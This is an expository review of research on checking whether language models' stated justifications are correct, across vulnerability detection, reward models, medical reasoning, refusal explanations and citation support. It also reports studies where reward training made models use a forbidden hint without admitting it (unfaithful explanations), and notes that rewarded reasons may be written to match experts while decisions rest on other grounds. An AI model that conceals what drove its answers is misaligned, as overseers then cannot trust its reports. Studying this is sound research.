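Sun and Meng (July 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 Python vulnerabilities disclosed between 2021 and 2025, along with the patched versions. In one setting, the model saw only the function. In the other, their DREA system, it could also direct a smaller model to search the rest of the program for evidence. GPT-4.1 judged each stated reason against the CVE description and the fix, checking the type of weakness, the code blamed, the root cause and how an attacker would exploit it.

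| Model | Setting | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 100) | With an accurate reason | Lucky-hit rate | Patched functions flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% | 28 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% | 43 |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% | 45 |

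With DREA, every model correctly explained more vulnerabilities, but two of the three also had a higher lucky-hit rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 41 more vulnerable functions but correctly explained only 13 more. Sun and Meng think this is because the additional cases are harder to explain. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged more of the patched functions, so it may have become more likely to flag functions in general. A model that often flags code after the bug is gone will also flag some vulnerable code for reasons unrelated to the bug.

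When their reasons were wrong, the models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the reason, whatever the actual flaw was. This explanation fits poorly when the bug is a missing safeguard. One function in the benchmark checks whether a user may publish drafts in general, but not whether the user may publish the particular draft. A reader who sees only this function will see a permission check and may conclude that the code is safe.

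*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca et al., 2026) found far fewer wrong reasons. One person graded 986 explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini against the CVE records. The grader gave 928 full marks for correctness, which required the right vulnerability type, location and root cause. These are low-cost models, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the difference.

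The test was easier in some ways. It contained only vulnerable functions, so nobody knows how often the models would have raised the same alarms once the code was fixed. The models may also have seen these public vulnerabilities in training, but Lu and colleagues took part of their data from the same collection, so familiar data is probably not the whole explanation. The prompt may have helped too, since it asked for the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability and the reason before the label. It's hard to say how much each difference matters without running the same models through both procedures.

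### When the code is rewritten

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still give correct reasons when code is rewritten without changing its meaning. They took 100 small synthetic programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of programs with known flaws, and removed comments and names that gave the flaws away. They then rewrote the programs with 26 kinds of change, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, but kept the lines containing the bug the same. Two researchers checked that each program's meaning had not changed.

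The average reasoning F1 score fell from 53 to 27 percent with the basic prompt and from 62 to 48 percent with the guided one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 69 to 23 percent and from 96 to 80 percent, respectively. The only exception was Claude Sonnet 4 with the guided prompt, whose score rose from 51 to 58 percent. Its replies mentioned the inserted changes, and Lu and colleagues suspect that its training had prepared it for such rewriting.

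A model can therefore reach a correct reason through a shortcut, just as it can a correct label. It may associate familiar-looking code with a familiar diagnosis, or remember the program, since the Juliet programs have been public for years. Real programs are harder to rewrite safely, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### When a different reason is also valid

A model's reason can differ from the recorded one and still be correct, because real code can have several flaws and a CVE entry usually describes one of them. Some answers counted as lucky hits could therefore be discoveries of a different bug.

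Li and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, CVE-2017-7875. The function assembles a message from pieces and stores the total length in a variable that can't represent more than about 64 KB. If the message is longer, the stored length wraps around to a smaller number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. GPT-4o correctly called the function vulnerable, but its reason was that an incoming piece might be shorter than 12 bytes. That reason was wrong, since the pieces are always long enough in the real program, but it was reasonable because the prompt didn't include this information.

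GPT-4o also flagged the patched version. Its stated reason was that the function's call for more memory might fail and return a null pointer. The program actually shuts down when that call fails, but the prompt didn't include the code that does this.

Li and colleagues responded by supplying more of the surrounding code and scoring replies more leniently. On vulnerable code, a reply passes if it names the recorded cause, even if it also names others. This unfairly helps models that list many causes. On patched code, an alarm about something other than the repaired bug does not count as a false positive.

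An unrelated concern could also hide a model's belief that the old bug was still there. In strict mode, the model is therefore told to ignore that concern and look again, for up to four rounds. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67 percent accuracy in this mode, whereas most models scored 50 to 55 percent on labels alone without the extra code. The 13 models were from the generation of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and GPT-4o was the judge.

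Lu and colleagues let a model raise another concern without penalty only when the code was patched, which happened in only 14 of the 400 replies they read. On vulnerable code, they always counted a different cause as a mismatch. Sun and Meng counted a plausible but different vulnerability as an inaccurate reason, and any alarm on patched code as a false positive.

The strict rule is right for testing whether the model found the documented bug, but too harsh for testing whether it found any real bug. None of these studies reports how many mismatches were real bugs. Most of them probably were not, because the errors that Lu and colleagues identified were mainly misreadings and bad arguments, and a stock phrase about input validation is unlikely to identify a real bug.

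### Planting the error

An investigator can largely avoid this objection by creating the error. In *Solver to System* (November 2026), Berman, Subramanian and colleagues took 32 working programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves, and made a broken copy of each by adding small defects, such as a reversed sign or an extra term. The broken programs still ran but produced physically wrong results. The reference reason is the difference between the two versions.

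The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each with two thinking settings. Varying the comments and variable names gave 128 broken programs in all. Each model read a program and judged whether it was physically valid. It could then take up to six actions, such as running the program or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict and justification. When a model rightly rejected a broken program, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared its justification with both versions of the code.

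With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every planted defect in 31 percent of these justifications and made a false claim about the code in 21 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time. It made false claims in 4.9 percent of cases with low thinking and 3.2 percent with high. The test was the same for both models, so this is good evidence that newer models make fewer such errors. But the programs were textbook examples averaging 58 lines, so the improvement may be smaller on large programs.

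In one case, a reversed sign made a simulation's values diverge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, ran the program, got invalid values and correctly labelled it broken. But it attributed the fault to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was identical in the working version. Calling this a "lucky hit" is slightly unfair, because the invalid values were good evidence that the program was broken, and only the model's explanation was wrong.

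Planting defects does not completely remove the objection. The original programs were simple illustrations, so a model could fairly criticise other things about them. The judge also received a human-written note describing the expected symptom, but was told not to treat the note as "the definitive or only correct answer".

### Reasons with several steps

A medical answer often depends on a chain of reasoning with no single root cause. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which ten experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the model's explanation as a whole supports it. The score is then:

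reasoning score = expert steps that the explanation supports ÷ all expert steps

An explanation that supports three of four steps scores 0.75, whatever its wording or order.

The judge's scores matched those of human experts much more closely when it was given the expert steps. With the steps, it gave the 12 models average scores from 0.48 to 0.77, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. Without them, it had to work out which steps each question needed. It then scored nearly all the explanations highly, including many that the experts marked down, so every model averaged between 0.82 and 0.91 and the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27.

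The models were from the generation of GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with several specialised medical models. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69 percent. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model, answered only 38 percent correctly but had the highest reasoning score from both the judge (0.77) and the experts (0.76).

Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of medical reasoning, but part of the gap between accuracy and reasoning scores may come from the scoring method. An explanation earns credit for each expert step it supports and loses nothing for false steps, so a long explanation that considers many possibilities can score well and still end in the wrong answer. In one case the judge gave credit for a line of thought that the model later rejected. The scoring can also be too harsh, since a model that reaches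 the right answer by a different valid route loses credit for every expert step it didn't need.

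## Scoring justifications when several reasons count

A verdict of "match" or "mismatch" works well when a single fact makes the label correct, such as one documented bug. But many labels rest on several reasons. Suppose a teacher prefers one essay to another because the second has a factual error, lacks a conclusion and ignores the word limit. A model might agree with the teacher but mention only the factual error. A judge limited to two verdicts must give it the same score as a model that mentioned all three faults or one that mentioned none.

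In the essay example, the preference depends on the total weight of the reasons, so an investigator can measure what share of them a justification includes. In other cases, each reason is enough by itself. If an application breaks two rules and either one requires a refusal, a justification that names one rule is correct, but an applicant who fixes only that problem will get another refusal.

### Measuring the share of human reasons recovered

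Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their outputs. A generative reward model writes out its reasons before choosing the better of two responses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how far a model's reasons for such choices agree with those of human experts. It calls the measure rationale consistency and the procedure for computing it MetaJudge.

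The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into atomic reasons, each making one specific criticism. It merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks and praise. The researchers kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each (4.4 on average) and found no problems in the 93 cases they checked by hand.

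The model under test lists its reasons, most important first, and then makes its choice. Every model lists the same number of reasons, such as five, so that none gains an advantage by listing more. A judge model then scores from 0 to 1 how well these reasons match the human ones. A full match must make the same point with the same key evidence, and a remark too vague to locate the problem scores 0.

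Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Without this rule, a broad complaint such as "Response A ignores the instructions" could earn credit for several separate faults. The formula is:

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ ÷ Hₖ)

Here N is the number of items, Hₖ is the number of human reasons for item k, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives for that item.

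In one item, a user wanted adverts for something called "Tips", with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". Response A offered four adverts with hashtags, and Response B offered three short slogans. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B. The table shows which of the experts' reasons each model recovered.

| Experts' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
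|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the "play in advance" message | Missed | Found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The model o3-mini gave B credit for a heading that described its adverts as under 100 characters, without counting the characters. It also praised B's emoji and clear layout. The last reason in the table counts against the response that the experts preferred, so a model can get full marks only if it also identifies that flaw.

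However, the experts' list is open to dispute. The user did not say whether the limit was in characters or words, and Response A's adverts contain only about 65 words in total. A model that read the limit as 100 words would lose a quarter of the marks even though its interpretation is reasonable.

### What 19 models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Models with similar accuracy could score very differently on this measure. For example, o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

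The scores were almost identical when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of the main judge, Qwen3 Plus (R² = 0.983). The researchers also built a second test from 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators. The models ranked in a similar order on this test (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place.

These checks show that the measure is stable, but neither compares the judge's matches with a person's. It's hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 is, because the study gives no human score for comparison. Two groups of experts could agree on which response is better and still list different faults, in which case nobody could score close to 1.

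Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean accurate choices made for poor reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to protect a hidden goal, which rationale consistency does not measure. A low score means that the model's listed reasons differ from the experts', and o3-mini's remarks about emoji are not evidence that it intended to mislead anyone.

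Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using human reasons as the standard, because a valid justification can differ from the experts' and one that resembles theirs can rest on false claims. Their alternative, DeCert, needs no reference justification. It scores whether the claims and inferences are sound, whether they cover the issues that matter, and whether they are enough to settle the choice. The total is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply.

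DeCert scores whether the claims settle the choice by assuming that everything the justification leaves open favours the other response. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). A justification for choosing A establishes a lead of at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention style. In the worst case, the total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, which still favours A. If the weights were reversed, the worst case would be 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.55, so the same justification would not settle the choice.

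DeCert still needs a list of the issues that matter, and a language model writes it. An investigator who uses DeCert therefore does not have to collect human reasons, but has to trust that model's selection of issues.

### Rewarding correct reasons

Training that rewards only correct choices can make a model's reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1 to 21.1 percent. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent.

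They then trained models with a reward that also depends on the reasons:

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons for a wrong choice get no credit. The rationale score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. At each matching reason, one calculates the share of reasons up to that point that match, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and matches in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. With matches in fourth and fifth place, it is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16.

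Both parts of the reward are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

The combined reward also improved the choices themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent on two tests of choosing the better response.

| Test | Model | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 |
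| RM-Bench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-14B | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The researchers then used the larger model as a reward model to train another model. That model scored 69.1 percent on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0 percent when the reward model had learned from choices alone. On a set of hard prompts, the score rose only from 19.1 to 21.2 percent, and the margins of error overlap.

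Rationale consistency rose from 25 to 37 percent on the HelpSteer3 items, but only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent on the creative-writing comparisons, which had different annotators. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the kinds of reasons HelpSteer3's experts give. Training on choices alone lowered the creative-writing figure to 16.8 percent, so the reward did at least prevent a decline.

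Other studies also find that checking the reasons is useful. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model makes the correct choice for reasons that conflict with a reference judgment. This rate helped predict how well the reward model would work in training, beyond what its accuracy predicted. Sun and colleagues trained models to prefer the better-justified of two correct judgments. Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 76.2 percent accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 percent when trained on correctness alone.

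In software security, *From SFT to RL* compared several rewards for a small model that looks for vulnerabilities. A reward for the correct label left the model worse than before this stage of training. A reward for naming the correct type of vulnerability led it to call nearly all code safe, because "safe" was the easiest answer to get right. Rewards that depended on the root cause improved the model.

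The model might have learned only to score well with the particular judge that set its reward. To check this, the researchers had a different judge model grade the final version. The second judge gave nearly the same results, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 between the two. This is good evidence that the model's stated causes really improved.

### Why a rewarded justification is weaker evidence

A correct reason is normally some evidence that the model didn't use a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for giving correct reasons. The model may learn to use the reasons, but it may also learn to write what experts would write while choosing its label in some other way, since both earn the same reward.

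Wang and colleagues' training prompt asks the model to predict which response human experts will favour, which makes the second possibility easy to imagine. The reasons the model lists may partly be a prediction of what the experts would say. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* shows that these predictions improved, but does not test whether the listed reasons influenced the model's choices.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model, like any other reader, cannot tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons drove the choice. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show a possible consequence in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. To test whether the model used the solution anyway, they replaced the solution with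 one to an unrelated problem. The model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the real solution, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

A reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the response mentioned using the solution. Training on its preferences therefore rewards a model for using the solution without saying so. The researchers ran a similar test in which the model, instructed to avoid stereotypes, chose a pronoun for someone in a named profession. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue suggested, did not mention the cue, and answered differently without it.

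In the pronoun test, training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7 to 20.8 percent for single answers, and from 14.1 to 25.0 percent when the researchers took the majority of 16 sampled answers. With a second reward model, the share fell to 13.2 percent for single answers and 9.8 percent for majority answers. Across both tests and both reward models, the share rose in six of eight comparisons, so the effect is common but depends on the reward model.

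Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model evidence about the cause of each answer. If removing the cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the cue. This produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the pronoun test, the figure fell from 25.0 percent to 7.5 or 11.7 percent, depending on the version of the method, but in the algebra test the improvement was small at best. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which cue to remove.

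Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. In two small models, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with another. They argue that a reward from an outside judge, based on the correct answer, favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

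How much harm a reward does probably depends on what it encourages. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while the model still leaves many of the shortcuts it takes out of its reasoning. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes that the harm depends on whether the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the answer. The two rewards conflicted in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, because using the forbidden cue helped the model answer but admitting its use lowered the reward. Rewarding the experts' reasons may do less harm, since those reasons usually favour the correct label too, but none of these studies tested that.

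### A correct reason that leaves the decision unchanged

When each of several reasons is enough by itself, a justification can be entirely true and still mislead the person who relies on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines this problem in explanations of refused requests. Fixed rules make the decision and a language model only explains it, so a program can work out every correct reason.

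In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home that it could live in. Either fact bars the family from admission. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

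Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, a student who wants a particular grant does not get recourse from advice to apply for a different one.

A reason here is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. To give recourse, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites nothing from one reason, the person can change everything it cites and still be refused. An explanation that gives only one reason therefore works only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The housing reasons, assets and home ownership, have no fact in common, so neither works alone. In a set of access rules for a code-hosting site, all the reasons for a refusal involved the person's role, so giving any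 one of them was enough for recourse.

Such overlap is uncommon. Arunkumar examined seven rule systems, covering access to documents and software as well as US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, 95 to 100 percent of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. The figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants face the problem.

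### Asking whether the advice would work

Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models and tested whether ordinary checks of correctness could identify the ones that gave recourse. The test used AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than one that doesn't. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

When a refusal had a single reason, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason worked well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. When a refusal had several reasons, the same check had an AUROC of 0.49 across all 20 models. Checking how fully the explanation covered any one reason scored 0.48, as did checking how many of its cited facts were relevant. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 percent would have left the person with another refusal.

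Judge models did little better when asked whether the reasons were true. Three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62. They did better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited. The AUROC was then 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The judges had the rules and the facts of the case both times, so the improvement came from the wording of the question.

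The strongest models usually avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse in 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23 percent for Gemma-3-12B. But every group of models did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the percentage of explanations that gave recourse.

| Number of reasons | 11 smaller open models | The same models, asked for every rule | 5 frontier models |
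|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 99 |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 98 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 84 |

The middle column shows the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt asking the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal. The explanations became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. Asking the model what the person would need to change did not help any of the three small models Arunkumar tried it on.

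Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would get the request approved, even a change it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also tested the specific changes that three small models recommended. When an explanation passed, following its advice exactly got the request approved only 59 to 64 percent of the time. An explanation can also pass by citing every fact the person could change, so an investigator should also check how many of the cited facts are relevant.

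Official guidance can add to the problem. US rules on credit refusals require lenders to give the principal reasons and advise that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a lender can follow this advice and still leave out a reason that will block the applicant's next application.

Independent reasons also complicate tests with counterfactual inputs. In the housing case, removing only the excess assets or only the home leaves the decision unchanged. Someone who tested one fact at a time could conclude that neither mattered, although each was enough on its own for a refusal.

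## Judging whether cited evidence supports the label

Most inputs come without a reference reason, a record of why the label is right. When a model labels a new claim "refuted" or decides that a comment breaks a forum's rules, a judge usually has only the input, the label and the evidence the model cites. The judge can still decide whether that evidence supports the label.

The judge needs the evidence itself, because a model's description of it may be wrong. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model marks a forum comment for removal, with the explanation that a swear word in it is a personal attack. The comment uses the word to praise a restaurant's barbecue, but the explanation sounds reasonable to someone who hasn't read the comment.

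Poor evidence can also signal that the label is wrong. Elbakian and Carton compared the passages that GPT-4 quoted with those that people had marked as evidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the average F1 score was 0.76 when GPT-4's label was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong. On a set of health claims, the gap was much smaller (0.37 against 0.29) and could be due to chance.

### Four steps

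Without a reference reason, the check has four steps:

1. Confirm that each quote occurs in the source, which a string search can do.
2. Split the justification into statements that each make one point.
3. Compare each statement with the quotes cited for it, and with nothing else.
4. Decide whether the statements that pass are enough for the label.

Suppose a model labels the Harlow Bridge claim "refuted" and quotes "Buses and lorries began crossing it that August." Its reason is "Buses and lorries used the bridge every day, and both are road traffic." The quote establishes that buses and lorries used the bridge, but not that they did so every day. It also doesn't establish that they are road traffic, but that follows from the meaning of the words. A judge that rejected such statements would reject almost every justification. The other two statements are enough for "refuted", so the label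 stands despite the unsupported "every day".

Taken alone, the quote doesn't show what "it" refers to. Elbakian and Carton's results suggest that such missing context matters. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, GPT-4 scored 88.7 percent when given both the full paragraph and the evidence people had marked in it, but 82.7 percent when given only the marked evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 88.5 to 79.7 percent. A judge should therefore see enough of the surrounding text to resolve such references, and be told not to treat that text as evidence.

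### Relevance, support and sufficiency

Cited text can relate to a statement in several ways, and a judge that only answers "yes" or "no" may confuse them. The examples below assume that the judge interprets "it" as the Harlow Bridge.

| Relation | Cited text | Statement | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | "The Harlow Bridge opened to people on foot in May 1931" | Buses used the bridge. | The text is about the bridge but doesn't mention buses. |
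| Partial support | "Buses and lorries began crossing it that August" | Buses used the bridge every day. | The text establishes the use but not how often. |
| Full support | "Buses and lorries began crossing it that August" | Buses used the bridge. | The text establishes the whole statement. |
| Contradiction | "The council barred all vehicles from it until its demolition" | Buses used the bridge. | The text and the statement conflict. |

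The supported statements are sufficient if together they establish the label. The sentence about May 1931 fully supports "People walked across the bridge", but that statement is not sufficient for "refuted", because it does not show that the bridge carried road traffic. "Buses used the bridge" is sufficient by itself.

The sentence about buses supports the label "refuted" because it contradicts the original claim that the bridge never carried road traffic. In fact-checking, such a contradiction is easy to mistake for a fault in the justification. The justification would be at fault only if the sentence contradicted one of the model's own statements.

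Counting shared words cannot distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that refute it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that supporting and refuting passages from SciFact had almost the same small vocabulary overlap with the claims (0.064 and 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model trained to judge attribution separated them better, giving the supporting passages an average support score of 0.83 and the refuting ones 0.50.

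### A prompt for the judge

The following prompt covers the last two steps, after a program has checked the quotes and split the justification into statements.

```
You will see an INPUT, some CONTEXT, a list of QUOTES and a list of
STATEMENTS. Each statement names the quotes it relies on.

The judge should use only the named quotes as evidence and assume that they are accurate. It may rely on the ordinary meaning of words, but not on anything else it knows about the subject, even if it is sure of it. INPUT and CONTEXT show what the quotes refer to, but they are not evidence. To count as support, a quote must establish the point rather than just be on the right topic.

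For each statement, the judge copies the words in the cited evidence that establish it or conflict with it, or writes NONE, and then chooses one verdict. The verdict is "contradicted" if a quote conflicts with any part of the statement, "full" if the quotes establish every part, "partial" if they establish some parts but not all, and "none" if they establish no part. A judge who cannot decide between two verdicts chooses the less favourable one.

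Finally, use only the statements marked "full". Which label do they
warrant for the INPUT: supported, refuted or undetermined?
```

The judge chooses a label without seeing the model's label, so the judge has no reason to try to justify the model's choice. A program then compares the two labels. A statement that is true by the meaning of its words alone, such as "buses are road traffic", needs no quote, and the program can leave it out of the list.

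Zhang and colleagues used several of the same rules in their study of clinical quotations. Their judge was not allowed to use outside knowledge and had to treat the clinical question as context. It also had to copy out the words that supported each claim before giving a verdict, which makes it harder to approve a passage just because it is on topic.

### The FEVER score

Researchers were scoring labels together with their evidence well before language models served as judges. Annotators for *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice.

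The annotators had to judge from those sentences alone. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. About 17 percent of the claims needed several sentences together. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. Either sentence alone is relevant but insufficient.

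The scoring rule gives no credit for a correct label with incomplete evidence:

FEVER score = items with a correct label and a complete set of evidence ÷ all items

A correct "not enough info" label needs no evidence, and if a claim has several complete sets of evidence, any one is enough. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.9 percent of claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 31.9 percent, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked the necessary evidence. The gap soon narrowed. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the competition's winning system labelled 68.2 percent of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.2 percent.

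The FEVER score still depends on a reference, because a program compares the cited sentences with those the annotators recorded. The annotators missed some valid evidence. After the competition, volunteers examined evidence that the systems had found for 618 claims and identified 308 further sets of evidence that supported or refuted them. The score also doesn't penalise extra sentences, so a system could come second even though only 22 percent of the sentences it returned were in the recorded evidence. A judge that reads the evidence can accept a valid passage that nobody recorded, but it may also accept an invalid one.

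### From annotators to automatic judges

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) extended the question from labelled claims to any text that a model writes. In its scheme, AIS ("attributable to identified sources"), people judge whether a source supports a model's output. The paper applied AIS to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables, all of which are supposed to be based on a given source.

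ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, automated a similar judgement with an NLI model. The cited passage is the premise and the language model's sentence is the hypothesis, so entailment counts as support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reports that even the best models on ALCE lacked complete citation support half the time. An NLI judge has the weaknesses of any NLI model. If it relied on word overlap, as BERT did on HANS, it would approve many passages that share words with the sentence but don't support it.

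AttributionBench (2024) tested the judges themselves. Goo and colleagues cite it as showing that judging support is hard even for strong models.

### Partial support in clinical answers

Current judges often distinguish degrees of support, and the results can depend heavily on which degree counts as a pass. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 645 of its claims. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated 244 of these claims fully supported, 399 partially supported and 2 unsupported, and found no contradictions. The pass rate is 38 percent if a claim needs full support and nearly 100 percent if partial support is enough.

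In 347 of the 401 claims not fully supported by their quotes, Claude Opus 5 had added something the quote did not mention. Another 40 overstated a recommendation, for example by turning "may" into "should". A few applied advice to too broad a group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

Most of the additions were supported elsewhere in the input. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and it found support for 316 of the 345 partially supported claims with additions. Counting these as fully supported raises the fully supported share of all Claude Opus 5's claims to 85.1 percent. A failed support check may therefore mean only that the model quoted too little. An investigator can test this by searching the rest of the input before concluding that the label has no good grounds.

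Two of the researchers independently rated 70 of the pairs, and their agreement with the judge (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.85). Both accepted all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts. In every disagreement, the judge gave less credit than the researcher did, which fits its instruction to choose the less favourable verdict when undecided.

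### Mistaking the right topic for support

Models judging legal citations often make the opposite mistake and accept passages that don't support the point they are cited for. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, which commonly point to a particular page of an earlier case, and introduced errors by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited nearby, or changing only the page. Each model received the citing paragraph and the cited text, and decided whether the text supported the point.

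The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Legal analysts agreed with the intended answers only 84 to 88 percent of the time, so some altered citations may have remained valid by chance, and the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

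In one example, an opinion quotes an earlier case as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that isn't there. It made a similar false claim about the express wording of about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. Where the citing paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page in 92 percent of GPT-5's misses. A string search would have flagged these before any model judged them.

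Verma then changed the prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows the results for court opinions as percentages.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, basic prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations rejected, basic prompt | Valid citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
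| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 66.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
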